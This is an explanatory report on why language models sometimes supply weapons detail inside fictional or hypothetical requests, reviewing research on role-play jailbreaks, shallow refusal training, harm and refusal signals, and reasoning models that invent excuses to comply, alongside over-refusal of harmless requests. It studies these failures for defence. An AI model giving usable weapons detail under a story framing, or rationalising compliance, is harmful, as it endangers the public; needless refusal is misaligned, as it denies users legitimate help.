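# Why language models may give weapons detail in fictional or hypothetical framings, and how refusal training tries to prevent it

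## What the problem is, and the terms needed to follow it

Companies that build chatbots train them to refuse requests for help making weapons. This training works fairly well when a user asks openly, but less reliably when the same question is framed as fiction or a hypothetical. For example, a chatbot that has just refused to give weapons instructions may provide them if the user says a character in a story needs to know. A reader could copy the same information out of the story and use it.

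*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reports a closely related failure in one of the company's own models, o3. The model received two technical questions about pyrotechnics that asked for exactly the same information. It answered one in full and refused the other with a one-line apology. Neither question had a fictional framing, but the refused one sounded more like something a person with a bad purpose would write. This is a single example showing that wording can decide the answer, and it doesn't measure how much a fictional setting would add to that effect.

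The written rules do not allow weapons detail in fictional or hypothetical framings. A developer's *safety policy*, or specification, sets out what its models may and may not output, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public example. It forbids detailed, actionable steps for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, with no exception for informational or historical questions, and no user or business customer can override this rule. One of its sample requests opens with a supposition, and the reply that OpenAI marks as correct is a flat refusal. OpenAI has revised the document since then, including in October 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), compared the October version with the one it replaced and found the company's "red line" principles unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same. Writing a rule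 does not by itself make a model follow it, and OpenAI conceded in the 2025 text that its released models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A language model is a program that calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. These pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous collection of writing. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then calculates a penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 1/2 and 4.6 when p is 1/100. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to slightly reduce the penalty on that passage. After enough repetitions,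 the model predicts text well. It has also learned a good deal about the world, because it is hard to predict the next word of a chemistry textbook without some grasp of chemistry.

Pre-training applies the same training formula to a textbook, a thriller, a soup recipe and a passage most people would not want circulated. On its own, it does not teach a model to treat any of them differently.

A model that has only been pre-trained may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, because many web pages contain lists of questions. Language models can continue any input, as OpenAI explains, but the company fine-tunes its own models on conversations. A conversation is a list of messages, each labelled with its source, and the model plays only the assistant. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the pre-trained weights, and it commonly has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning,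 the model learns to predict good replies that the developer has assembled. In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, a scoring system rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

Refusal training happens at this stage, after pre-training. The model generates a refusal token by token, like any other reply, and training makes an apology the most likely continuation of certain kinds of request. The underlying information generally stays in the weights. The o3 example is good evidence of that, because the model that apologised for one question could answer the other. A developer can also use a separate program to check messages going into or out of the model and block some of them, which can work even when the model itself would have answered.

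Refusals differ in how much help they still offer the user. In one OpenAI example, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. OpenAI counts a bare "Sorry, I can't help with that" as a violation because the user has a legitimate goal and the assistant could have explained how to appeal the insurer's decision. It counts the same reply as correct when a user asks for help multiplying a dangerous pathogen.

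### The request and what surrounds it

A *framing* is the setting or purpose a request comes with, such as a novel, a hypothetical or a history lesson. A *direct request* asks for information without a framing. A reader mainly needs to distinguish the framing from the information requested to follow the research, because the same framing can surround a harmless question or a dangerous one.

Framing often changes a model's answer in welcome ways. For example, OpenAI allows a chatbot to swear when a user asks it to talk like a realistic pirate, even if the user doesn't explicitly ask for swearing. OpenAI also accepts that a model may give information in one framing that it would refuse in another. In its example, a model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, even though a thief could read the same list. OpenAI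 calls this "not ideal" but argues that it would be impractical to withhold everything that could conceivably be misused. If a thief does use the list, OpenAI treats that as misuse by a person and may act against the account.

That reasoning depends on the stakes being low and the answer staying general. The shopkeeper's list in OpenAI's example doesn't include instructions for carrying out the methods. With a mass-casualty weapon, the developer wants the model to leave out the dangerous part whatever the setting, though the setting may still change the tone, the characters and the amount of history. A developer therefore can't simply train a model to ignore framings, because the model still has to respond to them in most respects.

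The model should withhold *instructive detail*, meaning content a reader could act on, such as materials, amounts, the order of steps or troubleshooting. It can still give a general description. For example, a history of a weapons programme can cover who ran it, why a government paid for it and what it did to its victims without including instructive detail. The safety policy sets the exact line between the two.

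Many questions near that line are *dual-use requests*, which have plausible legitimate uses but could also help someone do harm if answered in full. Yuan and colleagues describe them as potentially harmful "depending on operational detail". Such requests are common in biology and computer security, where, for example, a vaccine researcher and a poisoner may need some of the same facts.

How much the detail matters depends on *uplift*, the improvement an answer makes to a person's real ability to cause harm, compared with what they could do without it. An alarming answer may provide very little uplift, because the reader could have found it in any library or because it is wrong. But public information can still provide uplift. In the covert government tests behind GAO's November 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*, chatbots turned information that was not new into attack plans within hours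 rather than weeks or months. In biology, Yuan and colleagues tie uplift directly to how detailed and actionable the response is. Developers can therefore use detail as a stand-in for what the reader will later manage to do, which they cannot observe in a conversation.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer tried to prevent through safety training. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a short briefing from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes several kinds, including role-play, without using the word "jailbreak". The definition depends on the model's output and not on the user's motive, so a novelist who asks in good faith for a convincing scene and gets a working procedure has jailbroken the model by accident.

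### Four people who might send the same message

Discussions of fictional framing often slide between four kinds of people. Each wants something different.

A sincere novelist wants a convincing scene. A scene convinces readers mostly through fear, haste, a smell in the room, and the character's competence as other characters see it. Correct quantities add almost nothing, since hardly any reader could check them. But if the model refuses to write the scene at all, the novelist gets nothing they came for.

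The curious student has just read about a war or watched a documentary and wants to know how such a thing was possible. A general description, along with the politics and the consequences, is usually enough. Occasionally a student asks for more detail purely out of interest, and that request can be word for word the same as one from a dangerous person.

Someone hiding a harmful purpose wants the story only for its instructive detail, but has good reason to word the request as a novelist or student would.

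Safety testers also try to get instructive detail from a model, but they do it to report the failure. They may work for the developer, for a government or independently. Their messages deliberately resemble attacks, and a model that became less strict whenever a conversation looked like a test would make the test worthless. OpenAI similarly says that models acting on a user's behalf should treat side effects as real unless told otherwise, even if the setting is probably an evaluation, because measurement depends on consistent behaviour.

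Nothing in the text a model receives proves which of the four wrote it. Some systems also supply information such as earlier messages, instructions from the business running the service or the user's age group, but none of these verifies the user's purpose. OpenAI notes that when outside software calls a model through a programming interface, the model cannot even establish whether there is an end user distinct from the developer. GAO says more generally that generative AI "cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious instructions or use".

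Researchers who classify requests by intent face the same limit. Yuan and colleagues used a language model to label about 9,000 safety-related prompts, sampled from real ChatGPT traffic, as benign, dual-use or malicious. They acknowledge that intent is "relatively subjective" and that their labelling leaned towards caution, sometimes marking arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. Because the labels were based on the prompt alone, a malicious request with a convincing false explanation can still be labelled benign.

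When a user says they want to hurt someone, the model can reasonably believe them. OpenAI's revised policy on wrongdoing, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, calls for a refusal in that case, even if the information is general enough to give to anyone else. A stated good purpose deserves much less weight when the request is for something dangerous, because someone who intends harm can easily claim one.

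It follows that a developer chooses an answer for a message, and everyone who sends that message gets much the same treatment. A rough calculation shows what this implies. Suppose a share q of the senders mean harm. Let H be the average extra harm when one of them receives the instructive detail, and B the average benefit of that detail to everyone else. Supplying it does more good than harm only if

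(1 − q) × B > q × H.

With one harmful sender in 100,000, the detail would have to be worth more to each honest reader than about a hundred-thousandth of H. For a weapon that could kill thousands, H may be enormous even after allowing for the likelihood that the sender fails, while B for a novelist is close to nothing. For a general account of the same weapon, H is tiny and B is not, so the inequality favors answering. Nobody has good figures for q or H, but the inequality still shows why it isn't enough that nearly everyone who asks is honest.

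### The two errors

A developer can fail by letting the model give usable instructions to someone who should not have them, or by training it to refuse harmless work, which researchers call *over-refusal*. Examples of over-refusal include refusing to write a scene for a novelist or to explain a date or a treaty to a student.

Models often over-refuse because they react to a word in the request. OpenAI says a model should simply answer the query "legal insider trading", since company insiders can lawfully trade their own firm's shares under certain rules. Its example of a bad reply apologizes and says that insider trading is unethical. Similarly, a model asked whether US rules on dangerous pathogens cover the Ebola virus should say that they do. The subject is alarming, but the answer doesn't help anyone build anything. OpenAI wants a model to refuse only when the company's specific limits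 or other rules require it.

A model can avoid leaking weapons procedures by refusing every message, or avoid refusing harmless requests by answering every message. Any report that a model has become safer therefore also needs to say how often it still answers harmless requests. The choice is particularly awkward for dual-use subjects when training allows only full compliance or outright refusal. Yuan and colleagues describe policy writers as having to choose between a blanket rule, such as never answering questions about virology, and a looser one that may let dangerous information through. They propose basing training more on what the answer contains and less on guesses about who asked.

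The errors also differ in how much harm they can do. A needless refusal wastes some of one user's time, though this adds up across hundreds of millions of users and affects people who work in medicine or security most. A leaked procedure for a CBRN weapon will usually lead to no harm, but in the worst case it could contribute to many deaths. A developer can therefore defend a good deal of over-refusal on that small class of subjects, but much less easily on lock-picking or the plots of war films.

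### The order of the work

Anyone who has to train a model to keep instructive detail out of its stories, or judge whether it does, first has to find the cause, because a model that fails to recognise a dangerous request inside a story needs a different remedy from one that recognises it and answers anyway. They then have to specify the line between description and instruction, because training has no definite target until two people reading the same answer would usually agree on which side it falls.

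After training, a model has to be tested with wordings it was not trained on, since it may have learned to refuse only particular sentences. The answers then have to be graded carefully, because an answer can open with an apology and still give the procedure, or look like a procedure and be useless.

Developers have to keep checking a model after its release, because attackers and security researchers keep finding new ways to manipulate it. According to GAO, the US standards agency NIST and others have found that no AI system can be fully secured. GAO lists filters on user instructions and separate AI systems that detect attacks among the available defences.

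## Why a fictional or hypothetical frame changes the answer

Researchers have several explanations for why a model that refuses a direct request may answer the same request inside a story. Some describe a fault in training and others describe what happens inside the model as it processes the request, so more than one can apply to the same failure.

### Conflicting objectives and gaps in training

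Two of the explanations come from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early study of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. All three models are long out of date, but researchers still use both explanations.

The first idea, *competing objectives*, is that developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and these objectives can conflict. They usually don't, but a request for a fictional scene can make them. Instruction training favours finishing the scene as the user described it. Pre-training favours a plausible continuation, and an expert character in a story seldom stops to refuse. Refusal training favours declining. The output depends on which of these has the largest effect on the probabilities of the next tokens.

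Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training formula. The formula OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, rewarded good answers, but it also penalised the model for drifting far from its pre-trained predictions and kept part of the original text-prediction penalty. Even safety training therefore had to balance safety against natural-sounding continuation. They argue that scale alone won't remove this conflict, because a bigger model trained with the same formula faces the same trade-off.

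*Mismatched generalisation* occurs when refusal training covers far fewer kinds of writing than pre-training does, so a model may understand a request in a form that its refusal examples never took. Thousands of direct questions paired with refusals may do little to teach a model to refuse the same requests in a screenplay or alternative history. Scale can widen this gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not understand some unusually formatted inputs and gave no useful answer, while GPT-4 understood them and answered with fewer safeguards.

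The experiments gave both ideas some support. Wei and colleagues began with 32 requests from the companies' own safety testing. Asked directly, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude answered none. Adding instructions that conflicted with refusing raised the number of unsafe answers. Most of that increase disappeared when the researchers used neutral or opposite instructions instead, so the extra text alone was evidently not the cause.

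Claude's results fit the coverage explanation. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role play, and every role-play attempt in the study failed on it, though other kinds of attack worked. But Claude also refused a harmless control request in the same format. It had apparently learned to refuse the format itself, which would also block a novelist's harmless role-play requests.

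Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training data or the weights, and they describe their confirmation of the two ideas as indirect. The ideas are also loose enough that almost any fictional failure fits both, because a story request usually contains instructions that conflict with refusing and is usually unlike the examples in a refusal dataset.

### Guessing who is asking

A model may also have learned to refuse based more on who seems to be asking than on what the answer would contain. Yuan and colleagues argue that refusal training focuses on the intent a prompt implies, and that it teaches a model when to refuse but not what makes an output unsafe. If so, a fictional framing changes the answer because it changes who seems to be asking.

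Bayes' rule shows how this could happen even if the guess is a sensible one. The odds that a sender means harm, after taking the framing into account, are

prior odds × P(framing | harmful sender) / P(framing | honest sender).

Suppose training has in effect taught a model to refuse whenever the chance of harmful intent exceeds 10%, and a certain direct request suggests a chance of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If honest people are four times as likely as dangerous people to use a fictional framing, that framing lowers the odds to 1 to 16, or about 6%, and the model answers. This kind of estimate can be right about the average sender even though the answer contains the same procedure that the direct request would have produced. The estimate also goes out of date once people with harmful purposes copy the framing, because the model still uses the ratio it learned in training.

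There is good evidence that framing can change how often models refuse even when the subject stays the same, at least for low-stakes requests. *DeflectBench* (2026) tested whether models would write fallacious arguments, and refusal rates varied sharply across its seven framings but not with the content of the claims. Some of the prompts named a fictional opponent, which could have caused refusals by itself. But the name appeared in every framing of those prompts, so it could not explain the differences between framings.

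This result doesn't show that the models were estimating intent, since framings also differ in vocabulary and in the kind of answer they call for. Guessed intent is a particularly weak explanation for bare hypotheticals, because starting a question with "suppose" reveals almost nothing about who is asking. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) uses a better test, keeping the task roughly fixed and varying only the stated intent.

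### Registering harm without refusing

These explanations don't establish whether the model represents the request as harmful in the first place. Researchers can investigate this by examining *hidden states*, the lists of numbers a model calculates at each token of a text. If harmful and harmless requests produce different numbers on average, the difference between the two averages gives a *direction*, and researchers can measure how far a new request's hidden state lies along it. They can also add the direction to a hidden state, which is called *steering*, and see whether the output changes.

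Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found two such directions where earlier work had mostly assumed one. They compared the model's hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the reply, which belongs to the formatting that separates user from assistant. The two positions gave different results when the model made mistakes. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered had hidden states resembling those of other harmful requests. Just before the reply, the same requests resembled harmless ones that the model had accepted. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. So the hidden state at the end of the request mostly reflected whether the request was harmful, while the one just before the reply mostly reflected whether the model was about to refuse.

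The harmfulness and refusal directions have little in common. Zhao and colleagues report in their conference slides a similarity of about 0.1 between them in Llama 2, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But steering along either one can make a model refuse a harmless request, so the researchers needed a test in which harm and refusal would lead to different words. They asked the model whether a request, such as one for help baking a cake, could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

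A reader commenting on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong, objected that the refusal direction might only make refusal-sounding words more likely. Answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The researchers largely agreed, saying the direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting those words directly. The objection applies less to the harmfulness direction, which changed the model's judgment in a test that didn't call for a refusal.

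In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) later found a similar separation in three other models, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 to 8 billion weights. In the early layers, the first stages of each model's calculation, the directions for recognising harm and for refusing were strongly opposed, with a similarity of about −0.9. In the deeper layers, they were about as similar as two random directions. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) adds a likely reason. Information about harm was already readable in models that had only been pre-trained, and later training mainly strengthened refusal.

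Fictional framing could exploit this separation by leaving the harm signal alone and weakening its effect on the reply. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested this for role play, and theirs is the closest study to the question here. For each harmful request they wrote a benign twin with the same topic, grammar and output format. They presented both twins plainly and inside four role-play settings, to models from three families. They then averaged the hidden states and subtracted the benign average from the harmful one. Call this difference r for the plain requests and d for the role-play versions. The score

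(d · r) / (r · r)

shows how much of the original contrast survives in the story. It is near 1 if the contrast is as strong as before and near 0 if little remains in that direction.

The contrast stayed strong at the request but shrank at the tokens where the reply begins. Where Chowdhury and colleagues could compare the two groups, it was weaker for requests that the model refused without the role play but answered with it than for requests it still refused. Because this is only a correlation, they also reversed selected changes that the role play had made to the hidden states, leaving the prompt as it was. Refusals came back, so the weakened contrast was at least part of the reason the model had answered.

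The study's role-play settings combined a persona, a scenario and instructions about the output. The effect of each element depended on which others were present, and one that did little alone could matter a good deal in combination. The study therefore can't attribute a fixed share of the failure to fiction itself. For these models and settings, it does rule out the simple explanation that the model fails to detect a harmful request because the request is inside a story.

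Other jailbreaks don't all work this way. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that some of them lowered the measured harmfulness of the prompt, which would prevent the refusal from starting. However, it checked its harmfulness direction by showing that adding it made models refuse harmless questions. Zhao and colleagues later found that adding either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction can do that, so the check doesn't establish which one the earlier study had measured. *HARC* (2026) measured the two separately and found that one type of attack weakened the refusal signal, another the harm signal, and a third both. A tester looking at a new framing therefore shouldn't assume that the model registered the risk and failed to act on it.

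### Safety training that stops after the first few words

Refusal training seems to have most of its effect at the start of the reply, which is also where Chowdhury and colleagues saw the signal fade. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the Llama-2 and Gemma 7B models before and after safety training in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. The safety-trained Llama-2 began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

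The opening words of a reply strongly influence whether the rest is a refusal. Researchers took versions of Llama-2 and Gemma without safety training and started each reply with a short apology and the beginning of a refusal. Llama-2's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, and Gemma's from 85.4% to 1.0%. Although these models hadn't been trained to refuse, they had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining usually go on declining. Safety training can therefore get most of its reward by changing only the first few tokens.

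Qi and colleagues then measured how far training had changed the predictions at each position in a harmful answer. They used KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Writing h₁ for the first token of a harmful answer h, and x for the request, the probability of the whole answer is

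P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁).

Training can bring this product close to zero by reducing only the first factor. The second factor can stay near 1, and in that case a model that gets past the opening of a reply will almost certainly write the rest.

Ordinary training does little to fix this. People who write example replies don't write ones that begin with dangerous instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with an apology almost never produces the harmful openings that training would penalize.

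The likely connection to fiction is that stories open differently from refusals. A scene usually begins with a place or a line of dialogue, and rarely with "I cannot." If most of the protection lies in the first words of a response, a request that calls for different first words could remove it, even if no one intended that. This is an inference from Qi and colleagues' results, since they did not test fictional framings. It would also explain only why a harmful answer continues once begun, so another explanation is needed for why the opening changes.

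To fix this, they fine-tuned Llama-2 on ordinary harmless conversations and 256 *recovery examples*, in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When a reply began with five harmful tokens, the original model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and the retrained model did so 2.8% of the time. With 40 harmful tokens, the rates were 57.0% and 4.5%. The model lost little usefulness, as its win rate against a reference model on general instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

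More recent work also suggests that safety training can affect text further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared training in stages with a standard method that teaches from pairs of better and worse answers. Staged training suppressed unsafe text more strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens, averaging 9.0 on the paper's measure, compared with 3.3 for the standard method. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the model's internal signal of harm becomes clearer as a harmful answer goes on, though researchers could read it well only at certain formatting tokens. *HARC* found that in some successful attacks the refusal signal returned strongly during the answer, but too late to change its course.

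### Reacting to alarming words

A calm, literary request may also get an answer because nothing in it sounds dangerous. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Read the Scene, Not the Script* that models rely too much on wording and too little on what would happen if someone used the answer. They say this reliance on wording also causes over-refusal, as when a model refuses to explain how to "kill" a computer process.

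Their benchmark separates the two kinds of risk by giving each request a background sentence that sounds alarming or innocent and a question whose answer is dangerous or harmless. The researchers wrote 150 groups of four requests, one for each combination. The mismatched requests test whether a model attends to consequences. If it does, it should refuse a dangerous question after an innocent background and answer a harmless question after an alarming one.

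None of the 12 models reliably avoided unsafe answers to the dangerous mismatches while still answering the harmless ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 18% of the dangerous mismatches but refused 65% of the harmless ones. Gemma-3-12B-IT refused only 18% of the harmless mismatches but gave unsafe answers to 69% of the dangerous ones. The Llama model may therefore have given few unsafe answers mostly because it refuses readily.

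The same study also trained a simple classifier on Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states, using cases where wording and consequences agreed, and tested it on cases where they conflicted. The classifier separated dangerous from harmless questions almost perfectly in the middle layers, but less accurately in the later ones. So the model had information about consequences that its replies did not consistently reflect. This resembles what Zhao and colleagues found, and suggests that the model relies on surface cues less because it can't detect danger than because it fails to use what it has detected.

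Wu, Quan and colleagues tried to fix this by fine-tuning models on 4,000 examples that reason about consequences before answering. Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe answers to the dangerous mismatches fell from 60.6% to 16.7%, but its refusals of the harmless ones rose from 26.0% to 53.2%. Training on the same prompts with general safety reasoning gave similar rates, 19.5% and 55.0%, so most of the improvement came from safety training on these prompts, and reasoning about consequences added a little. On a separate test of harmless requests with alarming words, the Qwen model answered slightly more often after the training and a Mistral model slightly less often.

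### Models that supply their own fictional framing

*Reasoning models* write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can lead a model to reconsider a dangerous request, but they can also produce a justification for answering it. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) found that models produced such justifications even when the user asked directly and offered no story or excuse. In the chain of thought, a model would assume that the user was testing security, doing research or writing fiction, or that the question was hypothetical, and then answer on that assumption.

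The study covered open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. The researchers compared reasoning models, including some from DeepSeek, Microsoft and Nvidia and the s1.1 series, with the models they were built from. On 313 harmful requests, the original models gave unsafe answers less than 5% of the time. After reasoning training, mostly on mathematics, science and code, the rates were between 60% and 95%. A judge model scored answers from 1 (completely safe) to 5, and the threshold for an unsafe answer was only 2, so these figures include some mildly harmful answers.

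Self-made excuses accounted for between 20% and 60% of the unsafe answers, depending on the model. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 to identify the excuses and checked its results against 250 chains of thought they had labelled by hand. Of the chains GPT-5 flagged as containing an excuse, 93.9% did, and it flagged 93.0% of the chains that contained one.

The models could still recognise harm. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal. When asked to classify the same requests, the models classified 95% to 99% of them as unsafe. A search of the s1.1 training data found none of the usual words from the models' excuses, such as "fiction" or "hypothetical", so the s1.1 models had not copied those excuses from the reasoning examples.

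Yong and Bach then tested whether the excuses caused the compliance or only accompanied it. In 102 hand-labelled cases, they stopped s1.1-7B at a sentence containing an excuse, kept the preceding text the same, and had the model rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone. The original sentences raised an internal measure of compliance by 3.1 and lowered a measure of perceived harm by 2.9. The replacements changed these measures by −0.2 and 0.1. Steering the model back towards perceiving harm after an excuse also restored refusals.

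Chowdhury and colleagues found that under role play the harm signal stayed strong at the request but was weak at the reply. Yong and Bach's results suggest that a chain of thought can weaken the signal later, one sentence at a time. Two other papers describe similar reasoning. *HarmThoughts* (2026) uses the term "intent rationalisation" for a model adopting a charitable view of the user to justify going ahead. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), before harmful answers, the model often reasoned that its rules did not apply.

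As a remedy, Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning added to its 1,000 reasoning examples. The model then refused more than 95% of the harmful requests without losing ability in mathematics and science. But about 37% of its safe replies still contained an excuse for complying in the chain of thought. The training had made the model less compliant overall, so it could make the excuse and still refuse. A developer who checks only the final answers could easily miss these excuses.

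Reasoning training weakens safety more in some models than in others. Wu, Quan and colleagues conclude that it mainly increases over-refusal, but their results support this for one pair of Qwen models and show the opposite for DeepSeek. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave unsafe answers to 84% of the dangerous mismatches and refused 9% of the harmless ones, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the same family, gave unsafe answers to 22% and refused 43%.

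### Does technical wording have its own effect?

Fictional framings make a request sound imaginary, but other framings can make it sound like routine professional work. Bugaud (2026) argues in *Unpredictable Safety* that models help more readily when a harmful request reads like an engineering problem. The study tested five open-weight models, with 12 to 70 billion weights, in seven areas of wrongdoing, none of which involved weapons. Each area had 20 scenarios, each in two versions, one asking the model to identify a harm and the other asking for help committing it. Running each version three times on every model produced 4,200 interactions.

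When asked to help, the models gave substantial harmful guidance 14.7% of the time for human trafficking and 85.7% of the time for designing surveillance systems. The subject area accounted for 36% of the variation between model-scenario pairs, and the choice of model for 15%. Bugaud also found that models often assisted with harms they had recognised. In 79% of the surveillance pairs and 4% of the trafficking pairs, a model correctly identified the harm in one version and provided help in the other.

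These differences are large, but they don't isolate the effect of technical wording, because the wording changed along with the subject. Surveillance requests naturally use the vocabulary of system design, and trafficking requests name an obvious crime. Bugaud's clearest example has the same problem. Within labour abuse, the models never helped to exploit migrants but helped with monitoring workers 84.4% of the time, and the law treats those acts differently. Comparing the two versions of each scenario doesn't isolate the effect either, because one asks for an analysis and the other for assistance, so they request different information.

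Bugaud sorted the requests by wording after the experiment, working alone and using overlapping categories. Each version of a scenario had only one wording, so there was no other wording to compare it with. Judge models graded all the answers, and no person checked their scores. The main judge, Gemma 3 27B, was also one of the five models tested.

Bugaud's paper suggests five possible causes of the models' behaviour and a test for each. Models may react to particular words, which researchers could check by substituting synonyms. Refusals may depend on how often a harm appears in training data, which researchers could test by comparing refusals with collections of text. They may also depend on whether US law makes the harm a crime, which a comparison with other legal systems could test. Engineering language may make the model more inclined to follow instructions, which tracing its internal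 calculations could reveal. A claimed professional role may make the request seem authorised, in which case removing the role should change the answer. Bugaud left for future work an experiment that removes each kind of wording separately.

Bugaud repeated the test with five closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic and found much lower rates, averaging from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 12.6% for GPT-4.1. The models again helped most with science fraud and surveillance. Bugaud reached them through a GitHub coding tool, which can add its own instructions and filters, so these figures reflect the whole product, not just the model.

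### Different causes, different repairs

If a developer misidentifies the cause, the fix may do little or may mainly increase over-refusal. For each explanation, the table lists what a developer would change and a result that would count against that explanation.

| Explanation | Repair it favours | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Change what training rewards when an instruction conflicts with safety | Failures are just as common when nothing in the story conflicts with refusing |
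| Mismatched generalisation | Add more varied framings to the training data | Failures persist in framings the data already covered well |
| Guessed intent | Train on what the answer contains | The model still answers when the user states a harmful purpose |
| Weak link from harm to refusal | Strengthen the link, or monitor the harm signal directly | The harm signal has already faded at the request |
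| Shallow safety training | Add recovery examples | A model that can stop mid-answer fails as often as before |
| Surface cues | Train on cases where wording and consequences disagree | Replacing alarming words with neutral ones changes nothing |
| Self-made excuses | Add safety examples that include reasoning | Rewriting the excuse leaves the answer the same |

Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation are the hardest pair of explanations to separate, since a story usually involves both. One test is to train a model thoroughly on one type of story, including harmless versions that it should answer, and then vary the instructions within that type. If the model still fails whenever the instructions conflict with refusing, training on more types of story won't be enough. If it does well on that type but fails in an unfamiliar genre with no conflicting instructions, the more likely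 problem is that training covered too few types.

*HARC* proposes training that couples the harm and refusal directions. Zhao and colleagues instead use the harm signal as a detector. On one model, Qwen2, the detector correctly classified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate safety classifier. Such a detector should work well only against framings that leave the harm signal intact.

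The weak-link explanation has the best direct evidence for role play, because Chowdhury and colleagues used matched requests and restored refusals by changing the model's internal state. This evidence doesn't rule out the explanations based on training. Conflicting objectives or narrow training examples could have made the link weak, and shallow training could explain why a failure at the start of a reply affects everything after it.

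In a more decisive experiment, researchers would ask for the same information every time, vary the story, the stated purpose and the alarming words independently, and pair each request with a harmless counterpart. They would record the harm signal at the request, at the start of the reply and during any reasoning. Outside researchers can do this with open-weight models. For a closed model, usually only the developer can examine the hidden states and check which framings the refusal training included.

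## Deciding what a model must withhold

Before a developer can train a model to keep weapons detail out of its stories, someone has to define what counts as weapons detail. An instruction such as "don't help anyone build a weapon" gives little guidance on what the model can include when it writes part of a novel.

OpenAI publishes its main rules, partly because it wants AI that more people can understand and help shape (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). But the public may see a less exact rule than the one the company uses in training. OpenAI (2025) points out in the *Model Spec* that a detailed policy on dangerous information can itself contain dangerous information. That is a good reason to keep parts of the policy private, but doing so makes it harder for outsiders to judge borderline answers.

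### Topic, intent and consequences

A developer can base the rule on the subject of the request, on what the user seems to want, or on what a reader could do with the answer. Fiction makes each of these criteria harder to apply.

A rule about topics is the easiest to apply, since a classifier can usually recognise a subject. But a ban on chemical weapons as a topic would stop a model from writing about soldiers gassed in 1915, even in a scene with no technical content. OpenAI treats some such refusals as errors. In one of its examples, a user asks for the volume of a sphere that they call a bomb, and the model should calculate the answer. A topic rule can also miss real danger, because a passage may contain a usable procedure without naming its purpose.

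A rule about intent requires the model to guess at a purpose it can't verify. Fiction makes this harder because characters have intentions too. A novelist who means no harm may ask for a speech in which a villain announces a plan to kill thousands. A model that mistakes the villain's intent for the user's will refuse a harmless monologue. If it considers only the user's apparent intent, it may supply a complete procedure because the user is polite and says it's for a book.

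If a user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, OpenAI wants its models to normally assume good intentions and help. They should never question users about their purpose to decide whether to refuse. Asking would achieve little, since a person with a harmful purpose can lie. OpenAI makes a similar point about its rule on political persuasion. If a model tailored persuasion to whoever the user claimed to be, anyone could get around the rule by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate.

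A rule about consequences avoids much of this, because a procedure works the same way whether a reader finds it in a textbook or in a character's dialogue. It is the best basis for a rule on fiction, but also the hardest to apply. Graders need enough technical knowledge to tell a working procedure from convincing nonsense, which is common in thrillers. The usable parts may also be scattered through a chapter, so graders have to read the whole passage and sometimes the entire conversation. A rule based only on consequences would also have the model give a general overview to someone who had just announced an attack.

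### From "advice or instructions" to meaningful facilitation

In 2025, OpenAI moved towards a rule based on consequences. Under its earlier policy, a model refused any prompt that sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing or too closely resembled such a request. Yuan and colleagues consider this appropriate for early models, such as GPT-4 at its launch in 2023, which did not reason before answering. They argue that newer models can make finer distinctions and give safe general information in reply to many prompts that the old policy made them refuse.

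The new policy depends on *meaningful facilitation*, which means asking whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". Yuan and colleagues name four dimensions of it, and they don't present the list as complete:

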